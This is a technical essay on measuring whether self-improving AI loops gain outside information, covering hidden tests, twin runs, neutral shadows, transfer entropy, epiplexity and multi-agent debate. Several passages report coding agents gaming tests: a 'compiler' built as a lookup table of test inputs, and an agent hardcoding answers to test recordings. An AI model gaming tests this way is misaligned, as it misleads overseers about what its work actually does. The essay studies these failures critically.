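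Research on agents that build prediction models has found much less overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) ran agents for up to several hundred iterations on eight datasets, and the scores the agents saw stayed close to their scores on hidden examples. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 past data-science competitions. When agents evaluated their own work, their average position on simulated leaderboards stalled, going from the 57th percentile after 24 hours to the 56th after 72. With a fixed, hidden evaluation, it rose from the 72nd to the 76th over the same period. Choosing the final entry by the score that had guided the search worked about as well as choosing it by an unseen score, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stalling to noisy evaluation rather than memorised data.

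Noise alone can make worthless edits look like improvements. If 100 edits have no effect and each measurement has a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring edit will look about 2.5 points better than the starting code.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because both teams held out examples of the same kind as those that guided the search, while He and colleagues' audit and blind tests all use other datasets. An edit that helps with every GSM8K-style word problem but nothing else would pass the two teams' tests and fail He and colleagues'. A loop that found such an edit would still have learned something, so a low ratio in He and colleagues' study doesn't prove that the loop took in no new information.

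The same doubt applies to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents visible tests of single features and held back tests that combine those features. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 points lower. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it certainly was, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But large programs are also hard to write, and weaker models had bigger gaps, as one would expect if they were trying to write a working program and failing.

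### Why the search narrowed anyway

He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to three effects that reinforce each other. The model that proposes edits favours some kinds from the start. The scoring favours small, safe adjustments, because bold changes often make things worse. The model then reads a history full of accepted edits and imitates it.

The share of accepted edits that are of kind $c$ is proportional to $\pi(c)\,\alpha(c)$, where $\pi(c)$ is the share of proposals of that kind and $\alpha(c)$ is the chance that such a proposal passes. Suppose the model proposes learning-rate changes twice as often as architecture changes, and each learning-rate change is five times as likely to pass. Accepted learning-rate changes will outnumber accepted architecture changes ten to one, even if the best improvements are all in the architecture.

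This would explain why raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hardly helped. An increase from 0.7 to 1.2 moved the final entropy only from 1.18 to 1.24. With more randomness, the model mostly found new ways to write the kinds of edit it already made most often.

Their remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, has three parts. The first draws several candidate edits and weights each by the inverse of its kind's recent share, so a kind with a 50% share gets a weight of 2 and a kind with a 5% share gets 20. The second stores the last 200 accepted edits and rejects any candidate whose description is too similar to one of them. The third is a gate that checks the audit score every ten iterations and restores an earlier version of the code if the faithfulness gap has grown too large.

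| Loop | In-loop gain (standard loop = 1) | Audited ratio | Blind ratio | Clusters of meaning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Weighting and memory | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 28% |
| Gate only | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 55% |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 21% |

The second row matters most for judging whether the loop is closed. Weighting and memory used no outside data beyond the in-loop score, which the standard loop already had, yet they raised the blind gain by roughly 60%. The standard loop was therefore failing to use much of the information in its score.

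Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found something similar with other tasks and models. Eight runs of one agent, with the same starting files and scorer, finished with scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and much more computing didn't close the gap. On 11 tasks, periodically clearing the agent's chat history while keeping its files raised the average normalised score from 0.45 to 0.55 for the same budget. Adding a second step, splitting the run into four copies at intervals and continuing with the best one, raised it to 0.71. Clearing a chat history brings in no information, so part of what held the agents back was their own past output. However, these results use the score the agents were optimising, not a hidden one.

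### An outside signal is not yet inflow

An observer who checks only for an outside signal would call He and colleagues' loops open and miss how much they had narrowed.

A keep-or-discard verdict often carries less than its maximum of one bit. If a familiar kind of edit passes 95% of the time, the verdict carries only 0.29 bits on average, because the loop could usually have predicted it. If an edit has no real effect, chance decides the verdict, so any information it carries is about noise.

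A loop can also take in new information that is useless. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the task was to identify Quran verses in speech transcripts. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its code in each run, largely answers to individual test recordings. The Quran has a little over 6,200 verses, so each answer could carry up to 12.6 bits. By the closure formula, this is real inflow, but it doesn't help with any other recording. The memorising stopped after the researchers added a hidden test set, removed the expected answers from the error reports, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. They made all four changes together, so nobody knows which one worked.

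Here a hidden test improves on the closure formula, because it gives credit only for information that helps with new cases.

### What hidden tests miss

A test stays hidden only while nothing in the loop responds to it. Bertran and colleagues worked out how fast it wears out when the loop learns only whether each submission beat the best so far. After $T$ submissions and $j$ improvements, the first of which is automatic, the number of possible histories is

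$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

For 50 submissions and seven improvements, that is about 14 million histories, or 23.7 bits. With $n$ test examples, the measured error rate then differs from the true one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence over all seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. This slow leak cost nothing in performance, since agents with yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents with full scores on all eight datasets. Direct access to the examples is far worse. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on those examples than on hidden ones.

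The gate in He and colleagues' remedy leaks in the same way, but apparently not much. With the gate, the ratio was 0.05 lower on the blind test than on the audit, compared with 0.03 lower in the standard loop, which never used the audit.

The blind sets are hidden from the loop, but they are public datasets from 2017 to 2023, so the proposing model's training data may have included them. A bigger problem is that a model could have reproduced all 12 published improvements from its training data, yet they passed the audit with a ratio of 0.93. A real gain on hidden data can therefore come entirely from knowledge the loop started with, or from computation that adds no new information.

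Hidden tests also cover only the skills somebody thought to test. A loop could collect rainfall readings for a year without changing any of the scores in He and colleagues' study. Once a model reaches the top score on a fixed test, the test can't measure further improvement. This is one reason Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, expect static benchmarks to become outdated quickly for models that keep improving.

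The five test loops show how much the outcome depends on the choice of test. Suppose a fixed model takes two exams, using each loop's accumulated output as its notes. One exam asks about rainfall on the days that the readings cover, and its answer key comes from a second gauge that no loop reads. The other asks for proofs of new theorems within a time limit.

| Loop | Rainfall exam | Theorem exam |
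|---|---|---|
| Closed | No gain | No gain |
| Fed with repeats | No gain | No gain |
| Noisy | No gain | No gain |
| Fed with new facts | Gain | No gain |
| Closed with a checker | No gain | Gain |

The rainfall exam identifies the one loop that takes in new information, which counting, surprise and tracing could not do. An observer with only the theorem exam would pick a closed loop instead and conclude that the loop with 20 fresh readings a round was learning nothing.

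## The case for cutting off the input and comparing

A hidden test can show that a loop has improved, but not what caused the improvement. A loop that gets better at proofs while it reads 20 documents a day might have improved just as much without them. The direct way to find out is to run the loop twice from the same starting point, once with the input and once without. If both copies end up writing the same things, the input contributed nothing.

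### Setting up the runs

A *twin run* is a copy of a loop, started from the same state, whose outside input the experimenter removes or scrambles. A full experiment has six steps:

1. Stop the loop at the end of a round and save its whole state, including the model's weights, the memory and the files.
2. Start three copies from that state with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's "random" choices.
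3. Give one copy the real input, one nothing, and one scrambled or irrelevant text of the same length.
4. Let all three run for a number of rounds chosen in advance.
5. Compare their output with a measure also chosen in advance, such as the number of distinct claims or the score on a hidden test.
6. Repeat everything with many seeds.

With the same seed, the copies make the same random choices until their inputs differ, so the input must cause the first difference between them. The runs are repeated with different seeds because a gap in one set could be luck. If real and scrambled text were equally useful, the real-input copy would beat the scrambled copy on all ten seeds only about once in 1,024 experiments.

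It also helps to know how far apart two copies end up when only the seed differs. In *Replaying the Tape*, a study of simulated evolution, Taylor and Hallam ran one system 19 times, changing only the seed, and compared every pair of runs. For AI agents this spread can be large. Cai and colleagues' eight runs of one agent ended up to 32 points apart, so a ten-point gap between one copy with real input and one cut-off copy would mean very little.

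### What the difference measures

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a copy gets real or scrambled text, and let $E$ be the result of the toss. All copies start from the same saved state $s$, so the closure formula becomes

$$I(S_{\text{next}};E\mid S=s) = \tfrac12 D(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,P_{\text{mix}}) + \tfrac12 D(P_{\text{scr}}\,\|\,P_{\text{mix}}),$$

where $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{scr}}$ are the distributions of the next state over many seeds, and $P_{\text{mix}}$ is their equal mixture. The result is 0 bits if the two distributions are the same and 1 bit if they never overlap.

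A simple way to estimate how much information the output carries about the coin toss is to have somebody guess from the output which text a copy received. If the guesses are right 90% of the time for both kinds of copy, the output carries at least 0.53 bits about the toss. The maximum is 1 bit because the coin has two equally likely outcomes, so the estimate measures how clearly the input affects the loop, not how much information the input contains. With 16 equally likely inputs, the maximum would be 4 bits.

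The experiment has a limitation because it replaces the loop's natural environment with an artificial one. In the earlier coin example, the closure formula correctly gives zero for the loop that copies its own echo. But if the experimenter swaps the echo for a fresh coin toss, the loop's next state changes half the time. So the experiment detects whether a loop depends on its input, and a loop can depend on input that contains no new information. For example, an agent that keeps its notes on an outside server would do badly without the server, even if the server only returned the agent's own notes.

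Random input causes another problem, because the closure formula counts noise as inflow too. Even text that the loop doesn't copy can change what a model writes, just by lengthening the prompt or interrupting a pattern. Comparing real input with no input picks up all of these effects. The scrambled copy gets much the same disturbance without the content, so a difference between it and the real-input copy is better evidence that the content mattered.

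How to scramble depends on the input. Shuffled words are easy to produce, but a model may react oddly to nonsense. An irrelevant article reads normally but brings in facts of its own. For measurements, a neater option is to keep all the figures but assign them to the wrong days. The loop then gets the same numbers in the same format, and only their connection with the weather is gone.

The measure in step 5 also has to respond to content. Scrambled text might well push a loop further off course than real text, so an observer who measured only distance or variety could conclude that the scrambled text was more informative.

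### Shadow runs in artificial life

People who simulate evolution had a similar problem in the 1990s. A simulated population keeps producing new genotypes (sets of inherited traits) as long as there is mutation, whether or not any are improvements. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) separated adaptive novelty from random drift by running a *neutral shadow* alongside the simulation.

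The simulation was Echo, John Holland's model of creatures that fight, trade and mate. Each time a creature is born in Echo, a random creature reproduces in the shadow population, and each time one dies in Echo, a random one dies in the shadow. The mutation rates match, and nothing in the shadow affects Echo. Any genotype that lasts in the shadow therefore does so by chance, not because it helps creatures survive or reproduce.

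Bedau and colleagues needed a number for "lasting". They gave each genotype $i$ a counter that goes up by one at every time step in which the genotype exists:

$$a_i(t) = \sum_{k \le t} \Delta_i(k), \qquad \Delta_i(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ exists at } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The *mean activity* is the sum of the counters divided by the number of genotypes present. Three genotypes that have existed for 50, 10 and 3 steps have a mean activity of 21. If the shadow's mean activity is also 21, chance alone explains that much persistence. Bedau and colleagues subtract the shadow's mean activity and count only the remainder as adaptation.

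A second statistic, *new activity*, picks out genotypes that have only just lasted long enough to look useful. The threshold is the counter value that is equally likely to occur in Echo and in the shadow. New activity is the sum of the counters in a narrow band around that threshold, again divided by the number of genotypes.

At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interactions and a high cost of living, both statistics were clearly higher in Echo than in the shadow. With rare interactions and a low cost of living, subtracting the shadow's values from Echo's left practically nothing, although Echo was still producing new genotypes. In the typical run with real adaptation, the shadow had more genotypes than Echo, because in Echo selection removes the unfit ones. Counting genotypes alone would therefore have ranked drift above adaptation.

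Subtracting the shadow can also overturn a promising result. de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, ran a different simulation 20 times, for 2 million steps each. Total activity appeared to grow without limit in eight of the runs. After they subtracted the shadow, it was bounded in all 20, and new activity was mostly zero. They classified the curves by eye, but the result was the same in every run.

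Their shadow used a refinement that Channon describes in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*. Without resets, the real and shadow populations drift apart by chance, so eventually the difference between them reflects their separate histories. Channon resets the shadow to the real population's state after every snapshot and adds up the differences that arise between resets.

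The analogy with AI loops is useful but inexact, because a neutral shadow removes selection rather than outside input, which Echo never had. The shadow is closer to the scrambled copy than to the cut-off one, since it keeps the pace of events but removes what made them meaningful. For a code-editing loop, a direct equivalent would be a copy that accepts as many edits per round as the real loop but picks them at random, ignoring the score.

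### The Mirror Loop experiment

The closest experiment to a twin run with language models is a small study, *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025). It had three lightweight models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their own answers ten times on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the 144 sequences, the model worked only from its previous answer. In the other half, it also got one outside check at the third iteration, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

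DeVilling measured how much each draft differed from the last by edit distance, scaled for length. Without a check, the average change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in iterations 1 and 2 to 0.087 in iterations 6 and 7. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. Accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed level or slipped, so the models weren't settling on the right answers. With a check, the change rose by 28%, from 0.148 at iteration 2 to 0.190 at iteration 4.

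This fits the idea that a loop without input stops producing anything new, but it is preliminary evidence at best. The instructions told the models to improve their answers without adding new information, except at the check, so part of the decline may come from following instructions. Edit distance measures changes in wording rather than content. There was no scrambled version to test whether an irrelevant sentence at iteration 3 would have produced the same rise. The 28% figure also comes from comparing two moments in the same sequences, whereas a twin design would compare sequences with and without the check at the same iteration.

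### Planted facts

An experimenter can make the comparison much clearer by adding a *planted fact*, which is available only from the input because the experimenter has just made it up or measured it privately. Suppose the input includes a rain gauge's serial number, 7316. If the experimenter drew the four digits at random, a guess would be right one time in 10,000, so a correct answer provides 13.3 bits of information.

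In twin runs, each copy can serve as the control for the other. A tester plants 20 facts in one copy's input and 20 different facts in the other's, then asks both copies about all 40. If each copy answers 15 questions about its own facts correctly and none about the other's, both copies received their input and retained it.

Repeating a serial number doesn't require much, though, so it's better to test whether the loop can use a fact correctly. The input might be a note that the gauge reads 2 mm too high until Friday's repair. A loop that has taken this in should later report Thursday's reading of 14 mm as 12 mm. Asking again after 1, 10 and 100 rounds would show how long the fact remains usable. Each question should go to a new throwaway copy of the loop, since a question is itself an input and could remind the loop of the fact.

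Planting facts in the input shows that a loop can take in new information, but not that its ordinary input contains anything useful. A loop that normally reads only repeated material could still pass the test perfectly.

### Estimates from a single run

If a second run is impossible, an observer can try to estimate the flow from the logs. The standard tool is *transfer entropy*, which Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defines as the amount by which a source's past improves the prediction of a system's next state, beyond what the system's own past already gives:

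$$T_{E\to S} = \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{p(s_{\text{next}}\mid s_{\text{past}},\,e_{\text{past}})}{p(s_{\text{next}}\mid s_{\text{past}})}.$$

If only the latest states matter, this is the closure formula. In one of Schreiber's examples, a chain of simulated units settled into a two-step cycle. Neighbouring units shared 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was zero because each unit's own past already predicted its next step.

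Text has far too many possible states to estimate these probabilities by counting, so *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to estimate them. The model scores each message twice, once with the full conversation and once with a mask that stops the message from drawing directly on one speaker's earlier turns. The difference between the two scores is the information flow from that speaker. In 300 conversations where one person asked another to give to charity, the flow from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction.

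Goodall and colleagues also found a lower flow when persuaders told personal stories. They attribute this to stories being self-contained and doing little to predict the reply. This complicates using flow to judge loops, because a story may bring in plenty of new information that the listener doesn't use in the next message.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, come closer to a scrambled control. They turn the closure formula into a share,

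$$\varepsilon_A = \frac{I(A;S'\mid S)}{H(S'\mid S)},$$

where $S$ is the message one side received, $A$ its reply and $S'$ the message that came back. The share is the part of the remaining uncertainty about $S'$ that the reply removes. When they replaced each reply in the log with one from another turn, the share typically fell by 87 to 92%, depending on how they chose the substitute. So the measure picks up the real pairing of messages. But they swapped entries in a finished log and nobody generated new responses, so the result doesn't show what the other side would have written. The data included only eight conversations between language models, of 25 turns each.

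None of these estimates can establish a cause. Suppose a loop reads a news agency's reports, and a blog copies the same reports an hour before the loop gets to them. The blog's past helps predict the loop's output, so the transfer entropy is positive even though the loop has never read the blog. Schreiber suggests conditioning on the common source, which works only if the observer knows about it. With twin runs, the observer could cut off the blog and see that the loop's output stays the same.

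*Information Flows?* (2015) goes further and argues that transfer entropy doesn't measure flow, because it attributes to one source influence that can't be located in any single source. In the coin example, where the next state is 1 only if $S$ and $E$ differ, transfer entropy assigns the whole bit to $E$, though $E$ alone predicts nothing. This seems a minor problem for deciding whether a loop is closed, because the bit does disappear without $E$. It matters more for measuring how much each of several sources contributed.

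The *Conditional Vendi Score* approaches the problem from the side of variety. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, split the ordinary Vendi Score, the effective number of different outputs, into two factors:

$$\text{Vendi} = \text{Conditional-Vendi} \times \text{Information-Vendi}.$$

Conditional-Vendi is the variety that the model adds by itself, and Information-Vendi is the variety that goes with the prompts. If $K_X$ holds the similarities between outputs, $K_T$ those between prompts, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, then

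$$\text{Conditional-Vendi} = \exp\!\left[H\!\left(\tfrac1n K_X \odot K_T\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac1n K_T\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, as in the ordinary score.

Suppose a model answers two unrelated questions twice each, giving text A twice and an unrelated text B twice. The Vendi Score is 2 regardless of which question gets which text. If one question always gets A and the other always gets B, the score splits into $1 \times 2$, and all the variety comes from the difference between the questions. If each question gets A once and B once, the split is $2 \times 1$, and the variety is the model's own. Jalali and colleagues compared generated pictures of many dog and bird breeds, made from similar prompts, with pictures of one dog and one bird in many different scenes. The pictures with changing scenes had the higher ordinary score, while those with changing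 breeds had the higher conditional score.

For a loop, the input documents would take the place of the prompts. The method fails if every document is completely different from the others, because $K_T$ then has zeros everywhere off the diagonal and Conditional-Vendi is always 1. The score then attributes all the variety to the documents, even if the loop ignored them. It therefore needs inputs that recur or resemble one another. It can also need a great many samples, so Jalali and colleagues offer a version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues.

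### Twin runs of the five test loops

Suppose that the loops treat whatever arrives as they did before. Suppose also that the loop fed with repeats ignores shuffled nonsense and would keep writing its 10 claims without any documents. The 20 instrument readings are 20 different rainfall figures, one for each of 20 days, and scrambling assigns them to days at random. The two closed loops have no input to scramble.

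| Loop | Extra items with real input | Extra items with no input | Extra items with scrambled input | Readings that match a second gauge (real / scrambled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | – | 0 / – |
| Fed with repeats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 / 0 |
| Fed with new facts | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 / about 1 |
| Closed with a checker | 20 | 20 | – | 0 / – |

The loop fed with repeats now correctly gets the same result as the closed loop, whereas tracing credited it with 20 new outside roots each round. The theorems appear with or without input, so they don't depend on it. Only the noisy loop and the loop fed with new facts change when the input stops.

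The observer still needs the second gauge to tell those two apart. The scrambled copy writes as many figures as the real-input copy, and without an outside record to check against, the noise looks like the readings. Checking against the gauge would show that, on average, only one of the scrambled copy's 20 figures lands on its proper day, by luck.

The row for the loop fed with repeats generously assumes that the loop can keep its 10 claims without the documents. If it couldn't, the cut-off copy would start to lose them, and an observer could mistake the difference between the two copies for new information.

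### What it costs

Small differences between copies grow quickly. Suppose that once their inputs differ, two copies have a 0.1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step. The chance that they still match is 37% after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000. Once they diverge, each copy builds on different text, and the shared seed no longer helps keep them alike. Only averages over many seeds can separate the effect of the input from the effect of the divergence itself.

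Channon's resets would keep the copies close together, but each reset would also give the cut-off copy everything the real-input copy has learned so far. The experiment would then measure only the input's effect between resets.

The comparison may need to run for many rounds because input can take a long time to matter. An agent might store a document in round 3 and first use it in round 300, and a comparison that stopped at round 50 would miss the effect. Running three copies for 300 rounds with ten seeds takes 9,000 rounds in total. That may be practical for a conversation between small models, but much less so for a loop that retrains a model every round.

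Some loops can't be rerun. If an agent has sent an email and acted on the reply, a second copy can't repeat the exchange, because the recipient has already read the email. Playing back the recorded reply works only while the cut-off copy writes what the original wrote. If the copy asks a different question, the recorded reply won't answer it.

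## Whether a closed loop can produce new information

Twin runs can show that the closed test loop with a checker writes its 20 theorems without outside input, but they can't show whether those theorems count as new information. If a closed loop can never produce anything new, an observer can establish that it is recycling its own output just by showing that nothing is coming in. Otherwise, a loop without inflow may still be worth running.

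### The case against

Along with learnable information gain, Wang and colleagues apply the general limit on closed loops to models that train on their own text. Let $X$ be whatever the model is trying to learn and $W_t$ its weights in round $t$. The model uses its weights to generate training data $D_t$, and training on that data produces the next weights:

$$X \to W_t \to (W_t, D_t) \to W_{t+1}.$$

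Applying the data processing inequality to this chain gives

$$I(W_{t+1};X) \le I(W_t;X).$$

This holds for any method of generating data and training, as long as neither step uses a signal about $X$ beyond what the weights contain, and the random choices in both are independent of $X$. Checking answers against true solutions breaks this condition. So does picking the best of 15 checkpoints by its score on held-out problems, although that choice can add at most 3.9 bits about $X$.

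The argument also needs $X$ to be uncertain, as last night's rainfall is. The answer to a maths problem isn't uncertain, because the problem determines it. The answer has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the weights is zero before and after training. The inequality then reduces to $0 \le 0$, however much the model improves.

Most of Wang and colleagues' tests are in maths, where their models did improve. Their main method treats the model's most common answer as correct, so the loop receives no reference solutions during training. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks still rose from 42.58% to 53.55% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.27% to 58.94% for one with 8 billion. Part of such a rise can come from learning to present answers in the expected format. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), changing only how the final answer was requested and extracted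 raised one model's score on GSM8K word problems from 66.2% to 87.1%. But format is unlikely to explain all of the gain on seven benchmarks.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes a different argument, about what training rewards. (Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting data that favours short programs.) Suppose a model with distribution $Q$ writes the training text for a successor with distribution $R$. The successor's average surprise is again the sum of variety, $H(Q)$, and distance, $D(Q\,\|\,R)$. Training can't change $H(Q)$, and $D(Q\,\|\,R)$ is smallest, at zero, when $R = Q$, so the successor with the lowest average surprise is an exact copy of the old model. If the old model writes "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, a successor that writes them 80% and 20% of the time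 has an average surprise 0.04 bits per word higher than a copy would, even if 80% is closer to the truth.

This assumes unlimited training text, perfect optimisation, a successor that can represent $Q$, and no goal other than imitation. With limited text, the successor drifts from $Q$, but only by chance. The assumption about the goal matters most. If a filter, a vote or a score decides which text the successor trains on, the loop is no longer only imitating itself. Zenil and colleagues accept this and say that any such criterion should be included in the analysis of the loop.

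So they have shown that copying a distribution isn't improvement, but not that a closed loop can't improve. They also argue that open-ended self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", meaning building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. The copying argument doesn't establish this much stronger claim, because even a majority vote changes the target.

Even a stored file can keep moving a closed loop in a useful direction. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that takes a share $\alpha_t$ of each update from a fixed distribution $P$:

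$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t.$$

If the share taken from $P$ shrinks as $1/(t+2)$, starting from round 0, the remaining difference from $P$ after 99 updates is 1% of its starting size, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the share shrinks as $1/(t+2)^2$, half of the difference remains forever. In both cases the share eventually becomes negligible, so an observer looking only at the current share couldn't tell which loop would end up matching $P$. If $P$ is a file inside the boundary, the model absorbs more of what the file already contains, but the loop as a whole gains no information.

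### Debate and voting

Choi and colleagues analysed whether several models can reach better answers by discussing a question. They represented each model's opinion as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The model picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Each time it receives an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It hears five answers, including its own, all from agents with the same belief. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the belief is still 0.6. In a single debate, it could rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.3, but the expected belief $p$ doesn't change:

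$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{all weights in round } t\,] = p_t.$$

The proof requires that, for each agent, the agents it hears (including itself) have the same average belief as it does. This condition holds when identical agents all hear one another, but it can fail when three agents form a line and each hears only its neighbours.

A more serious limitation is that the agents in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that reads a correct proof changes its mind as much as one that hears only the conclusion, so the model leaves out the main way that debate could help.

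Choi and colleagues also ran debates between five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | One agent, no debate | Agents' average, round 1 | Agents' average, round 5 | Majority vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 | 99.0 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
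| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 83.0 |

Accuracy on the medical and everyday questions hardly changed between rounds 1 and 5, which fits the theorem. Choi and colleagues call the paths "essentially flat", but accuracy on formal logic fell by nine points (on a test of only 126 questions). Accuracy on arithmetic also fell, and most of that loss seems to have happened in the first exchange. Debate therefore apparently lowered expected accuracy on some tasks instead of leaving it unchanged.

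The last column is better evidence that a closed process can improve its answers. Using only the model's own answers, voting raised the average across all seven tasks from 72.1% to 76.9%. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting makes the most common answer more likely to be chosen, so it helps only where that answer is already correct.

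Some of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' loop, which trains on majority answers, probably came from the model becoming more consistent. The model already favoured many of the right answers but often gave others. Training can make it give its favourite answer more often without any new information, but it will also do this on questions where that answer is wrong.

Choi and colleagues also tried an "oracle" version in which any agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This version raised the five-round average from 70.8% to 82.9%, but it requires someone who knows the answers. When agents instead adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, the average was 75.8%, still below a plain vote.

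### What a limited learner can extract

The case for closed loops starts from the fact that the data processing inequality does not account for the work of computing a result. Real learners have limited computing power, so they learn from calculations whose results an observer with unlimited computing power would already know.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define information relative to a learner with a limited budget. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$. A program costs its own length in bits, $|P|$, plus the average surprise that remains when it predicts the data. Let $P^*$ be the program with the lowest total:

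$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The two parts of that total have separate names:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

$S_T$ is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the learner has to store in order to predict the data well. $H_T$ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that still looks random. A long string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability and no program does better. A string that repeats 01 has little of either.

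A good pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. If it stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But to any reasonably fast program that lacks the seed, the output looks like nearly a million bits of noise. The computation has created apparent information, but the output's epiplexity is close to zero because it has almost no structure that such a program could learn.

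Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method uses the training curve. Let $P_i$ be the network just before it trains on batch $Z_i$, and $P_M$ the finished network. The estimate is

$$S \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right),$$

or roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network reads four batches of 1,000 tokens, and its surprise is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits per token. If the finished network averages 2 bits on every batch, the estimate is $3{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 4{,}000$ bits. On pure noise, the curve never falls and the estimate is zero. The researchers repeat this with different network sizes and amounts of training, and keep the combination with the lowest total cost within the computing budget.

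This estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A stricter method adds up the divergences between a teacher network and a student network that trains on the teacher's output, but it takes two to ten times as long. The training-curve estimate usually comes out several times larger, but the two methods tend to agree on which datasets have more structure.

One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change at every step according to a fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules and 8 bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, ran each for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each rule had a dataset of 100 million tokens.

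| Rule | Shannon entropy of the last row, given the first | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | Low | Low |
| 30 | 0 | High | Low |
| 54 | 0 | Medium | High |

Under each rule, the first row determines the last, so Shannon's measure can't distinguish the three rules. The models mastered rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving with more compute, because the rule produces moving patterns that a model can learn to recognise.

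Epiplexity can also fall when the learner becomes more powerful. In another experiment with rule 54, the best model below a certain computing budget had to learn more and more about these patterns. Above that budget, a model could run the rule step by step, which takes a much shorter program, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. An epiplexity figure for a loop's output therefore means little unless the learner and its computing budget are also stated.

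The mathematical results are weaker than the experiments. The proof that computation can greatly increase time-bounded information applies to pseudorandom noise, not structure. For structure, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, and the proof relies on an unproven assumption from cryptography. The evidence that simple rules can generate large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments that train neural networks.

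### Learning a game from its rules

The distinction is easier to see in a small game where two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The rules determine who wins from every position under perfect play. The player to move loses if the number of stones left is a multiple of four and wins otherwise.

The outcomes have zero entropy for anyone with enough computing power to work them out. Someone who knows only that a quarter of the piles are losing ones has 0.81 bits of uncertainty per pile, or 811 bits across all pile sizes from 1 to 1,000 stones. A program can remove all of that uncertainty by playing against itself until it discovers the pattern, and it can then play perfectly without having gained any information about the outside world.

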